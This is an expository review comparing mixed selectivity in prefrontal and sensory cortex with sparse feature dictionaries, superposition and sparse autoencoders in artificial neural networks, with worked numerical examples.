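These studies are hard to compare because they used different regions, tasks and tests. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem by using a public data set from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose mice all perform the same task. An image appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a water reward. In some blocks of trials the image appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80% of the time.

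Posani and colleagues modelled the activity of 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions with eight variables: block type, image side, image contrast, choice, outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron a profile of eight sensitivities. They scored the clusters in each region by comparing a neuron's distance to others in its cluster with its distance to the nearest neuron outside that cluster. The test required at least 50 neurons that the model fitted well enough, which only about 20 of the 43 regions had.

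Three regions had significantly better clusters than the artificial neurons, which had no groups by design: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary cortex for touch. Clustering became weaker from sensory towards cognitive regions (correlation −0.63). The comparison with artificial neurons was essential because, even in primary visual cortex, three of the five apparent groups also appeared in a sample of them.

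The neurons in these three regions are less specialized than the word "categorical" suggests. In primary visual cortex, the variables that contributed most to the clusters were the type of block, whisker movement, contrast and choice. One group of neurons responded to a combination of the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice, so their selectivity was mixed. The variables didn't include the orientation of edges, which visual neurons are well known for encoding. Posani and colleagues say the clusters are not well separated even where they are significant, and suggest that those in primary sensory areas come from the different inputs these areas receive.

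When they pooled neurons from several regions that had no groups of their own, clusters appeared in the somatomotor and medial parts of the cortex, and in the cortex as a whole. They did not appear in the pooled prefrontal regions. So the prefrontal cortex seems to lie towards one end of a gradient, with less grouping than most of the cortex but nothing unique about it. (The mouse's prefrontal cortex may have no close counterpart to area 46, where the 2013 recordings in monkeys took place.)

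*Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* reports similar evidence from mouse visual areas. Stimulus features alone best predicted 39.6% of units in primary visual cortex but only 21.3% in the highest area examined. The share of units that reflected both stimulus and behaviour rose from 7.7% to 18.6%. Another class, which depended on several sources, rose only from 28% to 32.4%, so considerable mixing is already present at the first stage of cortical vision.

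### How grouping limits dimensionality

If neurons fall into k perfect groups, each group acts like a single large neuron, and the activity patterns can't spread along more than k directions. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the groups are looser. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the population's main directions. PR is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if d directions share it equally. Unlike the dimensionality D, it gives little weight to directions with little variance. For M conditions and k groups at random positions, the largest possible value is

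PRmax = M × k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

where σ is the spread of neurons within a group. With 16 conditions and four perfect groups (σ = 0), PRmax is about 3. If neurons within a group differ about as much as the groups do from one another (σ = 1), it rises to about 7.8. Loose groups are therefore compatible with fairly high dimensionality.

The recordings fitted this account reasonably well. For 16 conditions made from four binary variables, PR increased from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation 0.75), and the formula's predictions for individual regions correlated with the measured values at 0.72.

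Separability, on the other hand, was above 90% in almost every region, sensory or cognitive. To measure this, Posani and colleagues first merged any conditions that a linear readout could not tell apart, which left 5 to 16 conditions depending on the region. They then sampled random dichotomies of these conditions and counted the share that a readout could decode on new trials. But a region that distinguishes five conditions can score as well as one that distinguishes all 16, so similar scores don't mean that regions carry similar amounts of information.

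The figure is also weaker evidence for interaction terms than it looks, because a dichotomy counted as readable if the readout was right at least 65% of the time. With four binary variables, one of the hardest dichotomies for a linear readout is the one in which the answer flips whenever any one variable changes. Even if the variables have only separate effects, a linear readout can classify 11 of the 16 conditions correctly, or 69%. With little noise, a population without interaction terms could therefore pass the threshold on most dichotomies. The prefrontal recordings from monkeys are stronger evidence for interaction terms, because the experimenters compared the neurons with artificial populations that lacked them.

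*The Brain as a Network of Meaning* reports that *Nature* published the paper on 15 July 2026 under a new title, *Rarely Categorical, Highly Separable Representations Along the Cortical Hierarchy*. The new title fits the results better than "always high-dimensional", since PR varied considerably between regions and only separability was uniformly high. The main findings have not changed, but the abstract of a talk given that April, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026), gives more prominence to the finding that neurons are categorical across the cortex as a whole but rarely within a region. It also adds a qualification missing from the first abstract, that separability is maximal only relative to the information a region encodes.

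Posani compares the pattern to a map of voters' opinions, on which whole areas lean one way but neighbours still disagree (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*). This may explain an apparent conflict with brain scans of people. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* reports that every cortical region contains spatially separate populations that distinguish levels of at least one aspect of a task. Each point in such a scan averages over a great many neurons, so a slight majority preference could make a patch of cortex look specialized even if most of its cells are mixed. Posani's collaborators have begun to investigate this using recordings of single human neurons.

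The clustering test has two limits as a test of the strong feature hypothesis. It can detect a few large groups of neurons, but it would probably miss many rare kinds of specialist. If a region had a thousand kinds and an experimenter recorded 50 neurons, hardly any two would be of the same kind, so the sample would look diverse. The hypothesis is also about directions in neural activity, which a test for groups of neurons can miss. If the activity of pure specialists were randomly rotated, the groups would vanish, but each variable would still have its own direction.

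### Rare specialists in vision and memory

The best-known argument for sparse features in the brain comes from primary visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, described a small patch of a photograph as a sum of learned patterns,

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

where the φs are the patterns and the coefficients a say how much of each one is present. They chose the patterns to reconstruct many patches accurately while keeping most coefficients close to zero. The patterns that emerged were small edges, each with a position, an orientation and a scale, much like the receptive fields of many neurons in primary visual cortex.

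Sparse autoencoders have essentially the same aim as Olshausen and Field's model, but they are fitted to a language model's activity instead of photographs. Olshausen and Field fitted their model to images rather than neurons, so it shows that sparseness is enough to produce such receptive fields, but not how sparsely real neurons fire or whether something else shaped their receptive fields.

Recordings from people revealed neurons that looked much more specialized. Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, in patients who had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of one person and to almost nothing else the patients were shown. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her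 in a masked film role, and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

Later work suggests that these neurons in the human medial temporal lobe are less selective than they first seemed. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated that such neurons respond to about 0.5% of the things they could respond to. If someone can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 people, places and objects, each of these cells would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. In an experiment with 100 pictures, about 39% of the cells would respond to at least one picture, and about three quarters of those would respond to only one. Most of the responding cells would then seem to stand for a single person only because the experiment used so few pictures.

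*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web in the human brain* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) found that when a neuron in this region responded to more than one person or place, the patient usually regarded them as related. That distinguishes concept cells from polysemantic units in language models, whose preferred inputs often seem to have nothing in common. One could describe a concept cell as representing a cluster of related people or places, which is a broader feature than one person but still an intelligible one.

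The same part of the brain can look mixed in other experiments. When people chased virtual prey, their hippocampal neurons combined gaze direction with the positions of several characters. The kind of variable may partly explain the difference. A person rarely encounters a particular actress, but their gaze always has a direction, so a sparse code can reduce neural activity much more for the actress than for gaze.

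### When it pays for neurons to specialize

Such a rotation loses no information, so neurons' specialization needs another explanation. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, derive one from the facts that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy.

Suppose a neuron's rate is

z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + b

where e₁ and e₂ are independent variables that range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, and b is the baseline that keeps z from going negative. Whittington and colleagues measure energy by the average of z², which equals the neuron's variance plus b². If the total variance is fixed, because the population must carry a certain amount of information, the only way to save energy is to lower the baselines.

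A neuron that mixes the variables with weights 0.8 and −0.6 needs a baseline of 1.4, because both terms will sometimes be at their lowest together. A pure neuron with a weight of 1 has the same variance (0.8² + 0.6² = 1) but needs a baseline of only 1. If the variables are uniformly distributed, the mixed neuron uses 72% more energy. Whittington and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, every neuron in the population that uses the least energy responds to at most one variable.

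They extend the result to networks that receive only linear mixtures of the variables. A correction to the published theorem adds the assumptions that the neurons' activity is a linear function of the variables and that the total strength of the readout weights is fixed. The result fails without these assumptions, so it does not apply to all networks with nonnegative units.

In simulations with six independent variables, simple networks developed separate neurons for each variable only when all the constraints were in place. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not produce this separation. This is compatible with the edges that Olshausen and Field obtained from sparseness, because any particular edge is absent from most patches of a photograph, while the simulated variables were uniformly distributed and hence always present.

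Deeper networks that had to undo a nonlinear distortion of their input had mixed neurons in the early layers and specialized ones in the later layers. The mouse cortex shows roughly the reverse, with its clearest groups of neurons in primary sensory regions. In the networks, the correct output was a linear function of the variables, so once the early layers had undone the distortion, the later layers had nothing nonlinear left to compute. The prefrontal cortex, by contrast, may still have to combine variables nonlinearly.

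Independence is a demanding condition, since most things in the world are correlated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that modularity depends mainly on whether the variables can take extreme values together, and does not require independence.

Let s₁ and s₂ be uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1, and compare one neuron that responds to their sum with two neurons that each respond to one variable. The total variance is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends on the squared baselines. The two pure neurons each need a baseline of 1, so their squared baselines add up to 2. If both variables sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, whose square is 4, and separate neurons are more efficient. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared baseline is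 only 1.44, and the mixed neuron is more efficient. The two options are equally efficient when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

With correlations, the exact condition for two variables is that

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

for every choice of weights that mixes them. Here cov is the covariance, and each variable has an average of zero and a sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. If the inequality fails for any pair of weights, the cheapest population contains mixed neurons. In one test, removing a single data point was enough to switch the best solution from separate to mixed.

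Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, separate neurons encoded the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused neurons to mix the two, but removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place had a smaller effect.

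They also explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. In one experiment with rewards, the grid cells continued to represent space alone, but in another their firing patterns warped towards the rewarded places. Rewards were more likely in some places than others in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. In the first, however, the animals also had periods with rewards at random places, so every combination of position and reward was possible. In the second, the rewards stayed in fixed positions all day. In simulated networks, the neurons for position and reward stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards. This explanation was made after the fact, and nobody has yet tested it by deliberately varying the range of rewards.

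According to this theory, mixed neurons may have nothing to do with flexible computation. Mixing can save energy when some combinations of values never occur. Neurons can also appear mixed only because the experimenter left out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that keeps track of three objects whose positions are correlated, with separate neurons for each. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mix of those two.

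Neither explanation accounts for the mixing in the prefrontal recordings without computation. In the task with the hidden context, for instance, all eight combinations of context, reward and action occurred, so energy alone would favour separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues accept that computing nonlinear functions probably explains much of the mixing in some brain areas, perhaps including parts of prefrontal cortex. Their mathematical results cover only networks that have to preserve the variables without combining them into anything new. A linear readout must be able to recover every variable exactly from such networks, whether their neurons are pure or mixed, so mixing that only saves energy leaves every variable with a feature direction.

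## Whether a mixed code can be rewritten as sparse linear features

A population of mixed neurons can still have directions with simple meanings. Whether sparse directions can describe all of the activity, including the interaction terms, depends on the number of directions allowed and what counts as a meaning.

### Rotating two feature directions

Suppose that one neuron follows the object and another follows the task. Each fires at 20 spikes per second on average and departs from that by 5. Now rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees, so that they no longer line up with the neurons:

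| Neuron | Object A, task 1 | Object A, task 2 | Object B, task 1 | Object B, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before rotation | 25 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Second, before rotation | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| First, after rotation | 27 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Second, after rotation | 20 | 13 | 27 | 20 |

Both neurons now have linear mixed selectivity. But the first neuron's rate minus the second's is 7 for object A and −7 for object B in both tasks, and the sum of the two rates is 47 in task 1 and 33 in task 2 for both objects. The distances between the four patterns are unchanged, so if the noise is the same in every direction, a linear readout does exactly as well as before.

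This is the rotation that Shi and colleagues give as one cause of polysemantic units. It leaves the angle between the feature directions unchanged. Other linear mixtures can reduce precision, but each variable keeps its own direction as long as the neurons differ enough from one another. Linear mixing is therefore not evidence against the strong feature hypothesis.

### Three dictionaries for the same 24 conditions

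Interaction terms are harder to rewrite as sparse linear features. Each of the 24 conditions in the 2013 prefrontal recordings combined a first object, a second object and a task type. A sparse dictionary describes the average activity in each condition as a sum of a few directions, or atoms. The obvious dictionary has ten atoms: four for the first object, four for the second and two for the task type. Three atoms are active in each condition, such as "A came first", "B came second" and "recall task".

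The sums of these ten atoms span at most eight dimensions. Adding any vector to all four first-object atoms and subtracting it from all four second-object atoms leaves every sum unchanged, as does subtracting it from the task atoms instead. Each of these two exchanges removes one dimension. The data therefore determine only the differences between atoms of the same kind. The separate effects can supply only eight dimensions, so if the population has all 24, this dictionary misses the 16 that come from interactions.

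At the other extreme, each condition can have its own atom, equal to the average activity in that condition. Only one atom is active at a time, and the reconstruction is perfect however the neurons mix their inputs. A dictionary of pairs lies in between:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Active at once | Dimensions covered | Example of an atom | Atoms for 30 binary variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single variables | 10 | 3 | 8 | "A came first" | 60 |
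| Pairs of variables | 28 | 3 | 19 | "A came first and B second" | 1,740 |
| Whole conditions | 24 | 1 | 24 | "A, then B, in the recall task" | 1,073,741,824 |

The whole-condition dictionary works for any population and any finite set of conditions, because an atom's coefficient can be any function of the situation, including one that equals 1 in a single condition and 0 in all others. If the number of atoms is unlimited, no set of average firing rates can refute the claim that activity is a sparse sum of directions. The recordings can only count against stronger claims, such as that there are far fewer atoms than conditions, or that each atom represents a separate part of the situation.

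Whole-condition atoms fail both of these demands. An atom such as "A, then B, in the recall task" is intelligible, but it describes the entire situation, and the number of atoms grows as fast as the number of conditions. A whole-condition dictionary also cannot predict the activity in a new condition, because it has no atom for it. If an experimenter leaves out one of the 24 conditions, the ten-atom dictionary can predict the activity in that condition from the other 23, provided there are no interactions.

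Pairs look like a poor compromise here, since they outnumber the conditions and still miss the five dimensions of the three-way interaction. They work much better with more variables. For 30 binary variables, which give more than a billion conditions, 1,740 pair atoms would cover all the pairwise interactions. If the brain's interactions mostly involve two or three variables, which seems realistic given the number of neurons that higher-order mixing requires, a list of intelligible atoms might remain manageable.

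Another option is to give each interaction term a direction of its own. With two variables x and y that are each +1 or −1, the activity is

h = m + xu + yv + xyw

where m is the average pattern and u, v and w are directions. The direction w can have a simple meaning. For the monkeys that learned an exclusive-or rule for colour and shape, it indicated that a reward was coming. This description is linear, and each direction may be meaningful separately, but it isn't sparse, because every coefficient is +1 or −1 in every condition. The same activity thus has several exact linear descriptions, and none of them is best in every respect.

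In practice, the dictionary will rarely be exact, and even a small error can matter a lot. Suppose the interactions account for 10% of the variance among the 24 patterns. The ten-atom dictionary then explains the other 90%, but a linear readout of its reconstruction can make fewer than 5% of the dichotomies. Low-variance components can also matter in language models. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a proprietary model in which one component of the activity for a concept typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped in the same component from another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials. Replacing everything else instead had this effect on only 5%. The small component was not an interaction term, but the result shows that a computation may depend on a component with little variance.

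### Coloured shapes and the sparsity penalty

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Lewis Smith in which a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours (red, green and blue) and three for shapes (circle, square and triangle). A sparse autoencoder with six atoms can learn these directions and activate two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine atoms, it can instead learn an atom for each combination and activate one at a time.

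Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but a common training objective also penalizes the sum of the coefficients. If the "blue" and "square" directions are one unit long and at right angles, their sum is √2 units long. The six-atom dictionary therefore represents a blue square with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2, while the nine-atom dictionary uses one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. As a result, training favours the nine combinations once the autoencoder has enough atoms to represent them, even though the network uses six directions.

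An atom for "blue square" can appear even in this network, which has no interaction terms, so finding one is not evidence of nonlinear mixing. The activity patterns themselves are a better test. Without interactions, the change in activity from a blue circle to a blue square is the same as the change from a red circle to a red square, and the nine patterns have a dimensionality of at most five. With interactions, the dimensionality can be as high as nine.

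A related problem arises when one feature implies another. Shi and colleagues cite an autoencoder trained on a language model, in which an atom for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short". A more specific atom for "short" activated instead and also encoded the word's first letter. Someone who read only the passages that activated the first atom could easily conclude that it represented the letter S and miss the exception.

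### Why a successful probe does not identify a feature

Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a linear readout meant to detect the feature from a network's activity. This test always succeeds in a population with the greatest possible dimensionality and little noise. If the responses to the 24 conditions really have a dimensionality of 24, a linear readout can divide the conditions into two groups in all 2²⁴ possible ways. An experimenter could toss a coin for each condition and train a probe that separated heads from tails, but this would not show that the monkey's prefrontal cortex represents the coin tosses. A probe could even reproduce 24 arbitrary numbers, one for each condition, because suitable weights always exist when the 24 activity patterns are linearly independent.

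A probe that reads the task type from such a population is therefore only weak evidence that the population has a feature direction for it. Cross-condition generalization is a stricter test, but even if a readout passes it, the rest of the network may not use the direction. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise "and" of their inputs readable, as long as only a few inputs are active at once. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of units. These networks are untrained, so a successful probe for "A and B" doesn't show that a network has learned to compute the combination for a purpose.

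### How superposition differs from nonlinear mixing

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, as a very small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and they share a single dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. But a readout that sets negative values to zero, using max(h, 0) for the first feature and max(−h, 0) for the second, makes an error only when both features are present. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature, which is 89% if each is present 10% of the time and 99% if each is present 1% of the time.

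This is superposition, with two features in one dimension. In the smallest example of nonlinear mixing, by contrast, the two variables object and task take up three dimensions, (x, y, xy). Nonlinear mixing uses extra dimensions for combinations of variables, so that the next stage can compute exclusive-or with a linear readout. Superposition reduces the number of dimensions needed, but reading the features accurately can require a nonlinear step. It also works best with features that are usually absent, whereas the object and the task in an experiment always have some value. In the 2013 recordings, three variables occupied up to 24 dimensions in a population of 237 neurons, which had more than enough dimensions available.

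The term "mixed selectivity" tends to obscure the difference between linear and nonlinear mixing. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity, meaning that individual neurons respond to several independent features. But they define superposition so that every neuron's activity is a weighted sum of features, which makes the mixing linear, with no interaction between features. Nonlinear mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons is therefore not evidence of superposition, and finding superposition in a language model would not show that the model mixes its features nonlinearly.

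A network could both compute conjunctions, such as "object A in task 1", and store many of them along overlapping directions. Conjunctions suit superposition well because each combination is rare when there are many objects and tasks.

Shi and colleagues separate nonlinear mixed selectivity, which they associate with the dimensionality of activity across task conditions, from superposition, which they associate with the number of features that a decoder can recover from a layer of a given width. Their theory covers only features that have directions, so a concept that a network represents nonlinearly is neither an example of superposition nor a counterexample to the theory. The theory depends only on the weak linear representation hypothesis, which the prefrontal recordings don't contradict. But the strong feature hypothesis is about everything the network computes, so its defenders have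 to find directions for nonlinearly represented concepts too.

One can often find such directions by using more atoms. In some language models, the activity for the days of the week forms a circle in a plane. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which dictionaries covered curved representations like this with many atoms, each active over a limited range of values, like a neuron with a tuning curve. Adding atoms kept increasing the explained variance well after there were enough to span the curve. As with whole-condition atoms, the description stays linear and sparse but is less economical. However, it is disputed whether the circle is itself a feature, because compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar shape.

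### Sparse dictionaries in image networks and in the brain

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched an image-recognition network for directions that were more interpretable than its units. They scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by a separate image model. For early layers, scores of this kind matched people's judgments moderately well. In a layer with 256 units, the directions they found scored higher than the units. K-means, which groups images with similar activity and uses the centre of each group as a direction, performed best, ahead of a sparse autoencoder.

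These results suggest that units are not the best axes for reading the network, but a simple rotation could produce the same advantage. The main comparison used 256 directions for 256 units, so it doesn't show that the network has more features than dimensions. The score also can't distinguish a reusable part from a whole condition. A direction for one narrow kind of image would score very well because the images that activate it most all look alike, even if the network represents them by combining simpler features. This may be why K-means, which assigns each image to exactly one group, did best.

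Klindt and colleagues then applied their method to three sets of recordings of visual responses in the brain. Their conclusions largely held for these recordings, which they took as a sign that the brain might use superposition. This is some support for sparse features in vision, where any one picture lacks most of the things that could appear in it. The result is hard to extend to the prefrontal tasks, because the 2013 recordings would give a sparse autoencoder only 24 average patterns to learn from, and any autoencoder with at least 24 atoms could memorize them.

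In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for sparse dictionaries in both brains and machines. They argue, first, that under certain assumptions a network trained to classify its inputs represents, up to a linear transformation, the variables that generated those inputs. Second, if those variables are sparse enough, sparse coding can recover them even when they outnumber the network's units. Third, because nobody knows the true variables, researchers have to judge the result by whether people can interpret it.

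They illustrate the first step by testing whether activity adds up. They showed a vision network separate pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activity for the combined picture was close to the sum of the activity for the other two. Across ten such examples, the effect was highly significant in the network's activity but absent from the pixels.

The test is relevant to the comparison with prefrontal cortex because nonlinear mixing is a departure from this kind of additivity, but it isn't very sensitive. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two patterns. In the earlier population, the object and task effects have a strength of 2 and the interaction has a strength of 1. The separate effects for object A in task 1 add up to (2, 2, 0), while the actual pattern is (2, 2, 1). The cosine between them is 0.94, which looks nearly additive, yet this interaction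 is enough to give the population the greatest possible dimensionality.

The second step also has a gap. According to Shi and colleagues, Klindt and co-authors present the same three steps in a 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, but acknowledge that the theorem behind the first step assumes as many variables as dimensions. This assumption excludes superposition, the situation in which the second step is most needed.

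Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study that converted dense numerical descriptions of words into sparse ones. The sparse version was much easier for people to interpret, and precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46% to 92%. But it predicted people's behaviour and brain scans only about as well as the dense version, so the scans gave little reason to think that the brain itself used the sparse format.

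Sparse dictionaries may nevertheless reveal similarities that a comparison of neurons would miss. Liu and colleagues show that standard similarity measures depend both on which features each system has and on how it mixes them. If two systems each mix the same 1,000 features randomly and independently into 100 neurons, their formula gives a similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. For trained vision and language models, similarity was higher between the atoms of sparse autoencoders than between the raw activities. By the same logic, a low similarity between a brain area and an artificial network would not prove that they represent different things.

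### Whether there is a single right dictionary

If a network consisted of a fixed list of features, different sparse autoencoders should ideally find the same list. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, all trained on the same layer of the small language model GPT-2. They checked whether any autoencoder had found "canonical units", their term for a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further.

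To test completeness, they moved atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some atoms duplicated existing ones, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the 1,536-atom dictionary had an atom for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the 768-atom dictionary.

To test whether atoms break down further, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one large dictionary. It described each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions from a set of 2,304. The atom for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

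The simpler directions explained about 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary. The remaining 45% might include something specific to Einstein beyond the sum of his attributes, like an interaction term, or it might only reflect the limits of the second autoencoder. Shi and colleagues point out that the test decomposed the dictionary's directions without examining the model's activity or intervening on it. The result therefore shows that the atoms have parts, but not that the model uses them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

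Dictionaries of the same size match each other more closely. When they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 atoms from different random starting points, 94% of the atoms in one had a similar atom in the other. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which the atoms that recurred across training runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other atoms mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied similar subspaces in each run. This resembles rotating two feature directions within the plane they span, which changes the axes but not the plane.

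Agreement alone wouldn't show that the atoms are right, so it helps to test the method on artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9% and the other three found almost none.

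The strong feature hypothesis is true of these data by construction. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find intelligible atoms in a real network, that is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and good reconstruction of the activity is only weak evidence for it. The test was hard, since 100 dimensions is close to the limit below which Liu and colleagues say exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. But the near-perfect result with equally common features shows that, at least in that version, the data contained the information needed to find the features.

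Korznikov and colleagues also ran the experiment in which autoencoders with nearly random directions scored close to fully trained ones. Using a real language model, they fixed the atoms' directions at their random starting values in one version and let them turn by at most about 37 degrees in another. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for the ability to edit specific facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, other parts of the restricted autoencoders could still learn. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test was informative in only one of the three layers tested, because even fully trained autoencoders scored only about 0.5 in the other two.

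In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized the language models' weights, then trained sparse autoencoders on these models. In many settings, the atoms were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. One possible reason for the similarity is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence, and a random network may largely preserve this structure.

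This result bears on the comparison with the brain because the theory of mixed selectivity also starts from randomly connected neurons. A network can mix its inputs at random through many nonlinear layers and still yield a dictionary full of atoms that people can name, although this kind of mixing was supposed to rule them out. Finding such atoms therefore doesn't show that a network computes with separate features, since a random network yields them while computing nothing useful.

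The one clear difference between trained and random models was in the atoms from later layers. In trained models, these responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Other tests separate the two more sharply. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test on GPT-2 in which an experimenter had to control the model's behaviour by changing only a few atoms, and dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones. Both tests compare the atoms with variables that researchers already understood, such as the positions of chess pieces, so they can confirm particular features but can't show that a list of features is complete.

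## Whether artificial networks mix variables as prefrontal cortex does

An experimenter can record every unit of an artificial network, choose its task and retrain it from a different starting point. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on versions of tasks used with laboratory animals, then measured cross-condition generalization and parallelism as Bernardi and colleagues did in monkeys. These experiments show which circumstances produce interaction terms and which produce reusable directions. Language models are harder to study this way because nobody has a full list of the variables they use, but a few experiments have begun.

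### One task, many tasks and arbitrary tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked how a network could recover simple variables from a scrambled input. They started with five independent, normally distributed variables. A first network turned these into an activity pattern with a participation ratio of about 190, in which about 4% of the units were active for any one input. A readout trained on half the range of the variables did much worse on the other half. A second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks from the scrambled pattern. The right answer to each task depended on which side of a random flat boundary the five variables lay.

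When the second network was trained on one task, the activity in its last hidden layer collapsed onto a line. With eight tasks, a readout trained on half the range classified the other half with more than 90% accuracy. With nine tasks, a readout for a variable's exact value explained more than 80% of the variance in the untrained half, although training had never rewarded exact values. The network needed up to 14 tasks if each task applied to only part of the range, or if each training example gave the answer to only one task.

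The reason is that the answers to any number of such tasks vary along only about five dimensions. A single five-dimensional arrangement therefore works for all the tasks, and training strengthens that part of the activity.

Johnston and Fusi then tried arbitrary tasks. They cut the space of the five variables into chambers, 32 in the simplest version, and labelled each chamber "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to two such tasks typically correlate at about 0.18 with 32 chambers and 0.06 with 243, compared with 0.32 for two tasks with random flat boundaries. A network trained only on arbitrary tasks developed no strongly reusable directions for the original variables. But a network that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries and more than 45 arbitrary ones kept its reusable directions and added a smaller nonlinear component. The resulting geometry resembles the distorted box in the monkeys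 that inferred a hidden context.

The result supports the weak linear representation hypothesis but gives little support to the strong feature hypothesis. The flat boundaries had random orientations, so training did not favour the five original variables over any other five axes in the same space. A direction for a combination of three variables would have been just as reusable as a direction for one. The variables were also not sparse, since each had a value on every trial.

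### What the activation function contributes

The same task can produce different geometries in different networks. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two groups of two. They compared two activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's total input into its output. The tanh function levels off at both ends, while the rectified linear function (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit.

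Both kinds of network learned the task. The tanh networks lost much of what distinguished the two clusters within a group, but the ReLU networks kept it. As training went on, readouts for groupings the networks were not trained on became less accurate in tanh networks and more accurate in ReLU networks.

A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that push it above zero, so training tends to strengthen whatever preference it started with, even for one cluster over the other in the same group. A tanh unit learns least from inputs it already responds to strongly, so its preferences within a group even out. When Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU function, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. The difference between ReLU and tanh also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image-recognition networks, though its size varied.

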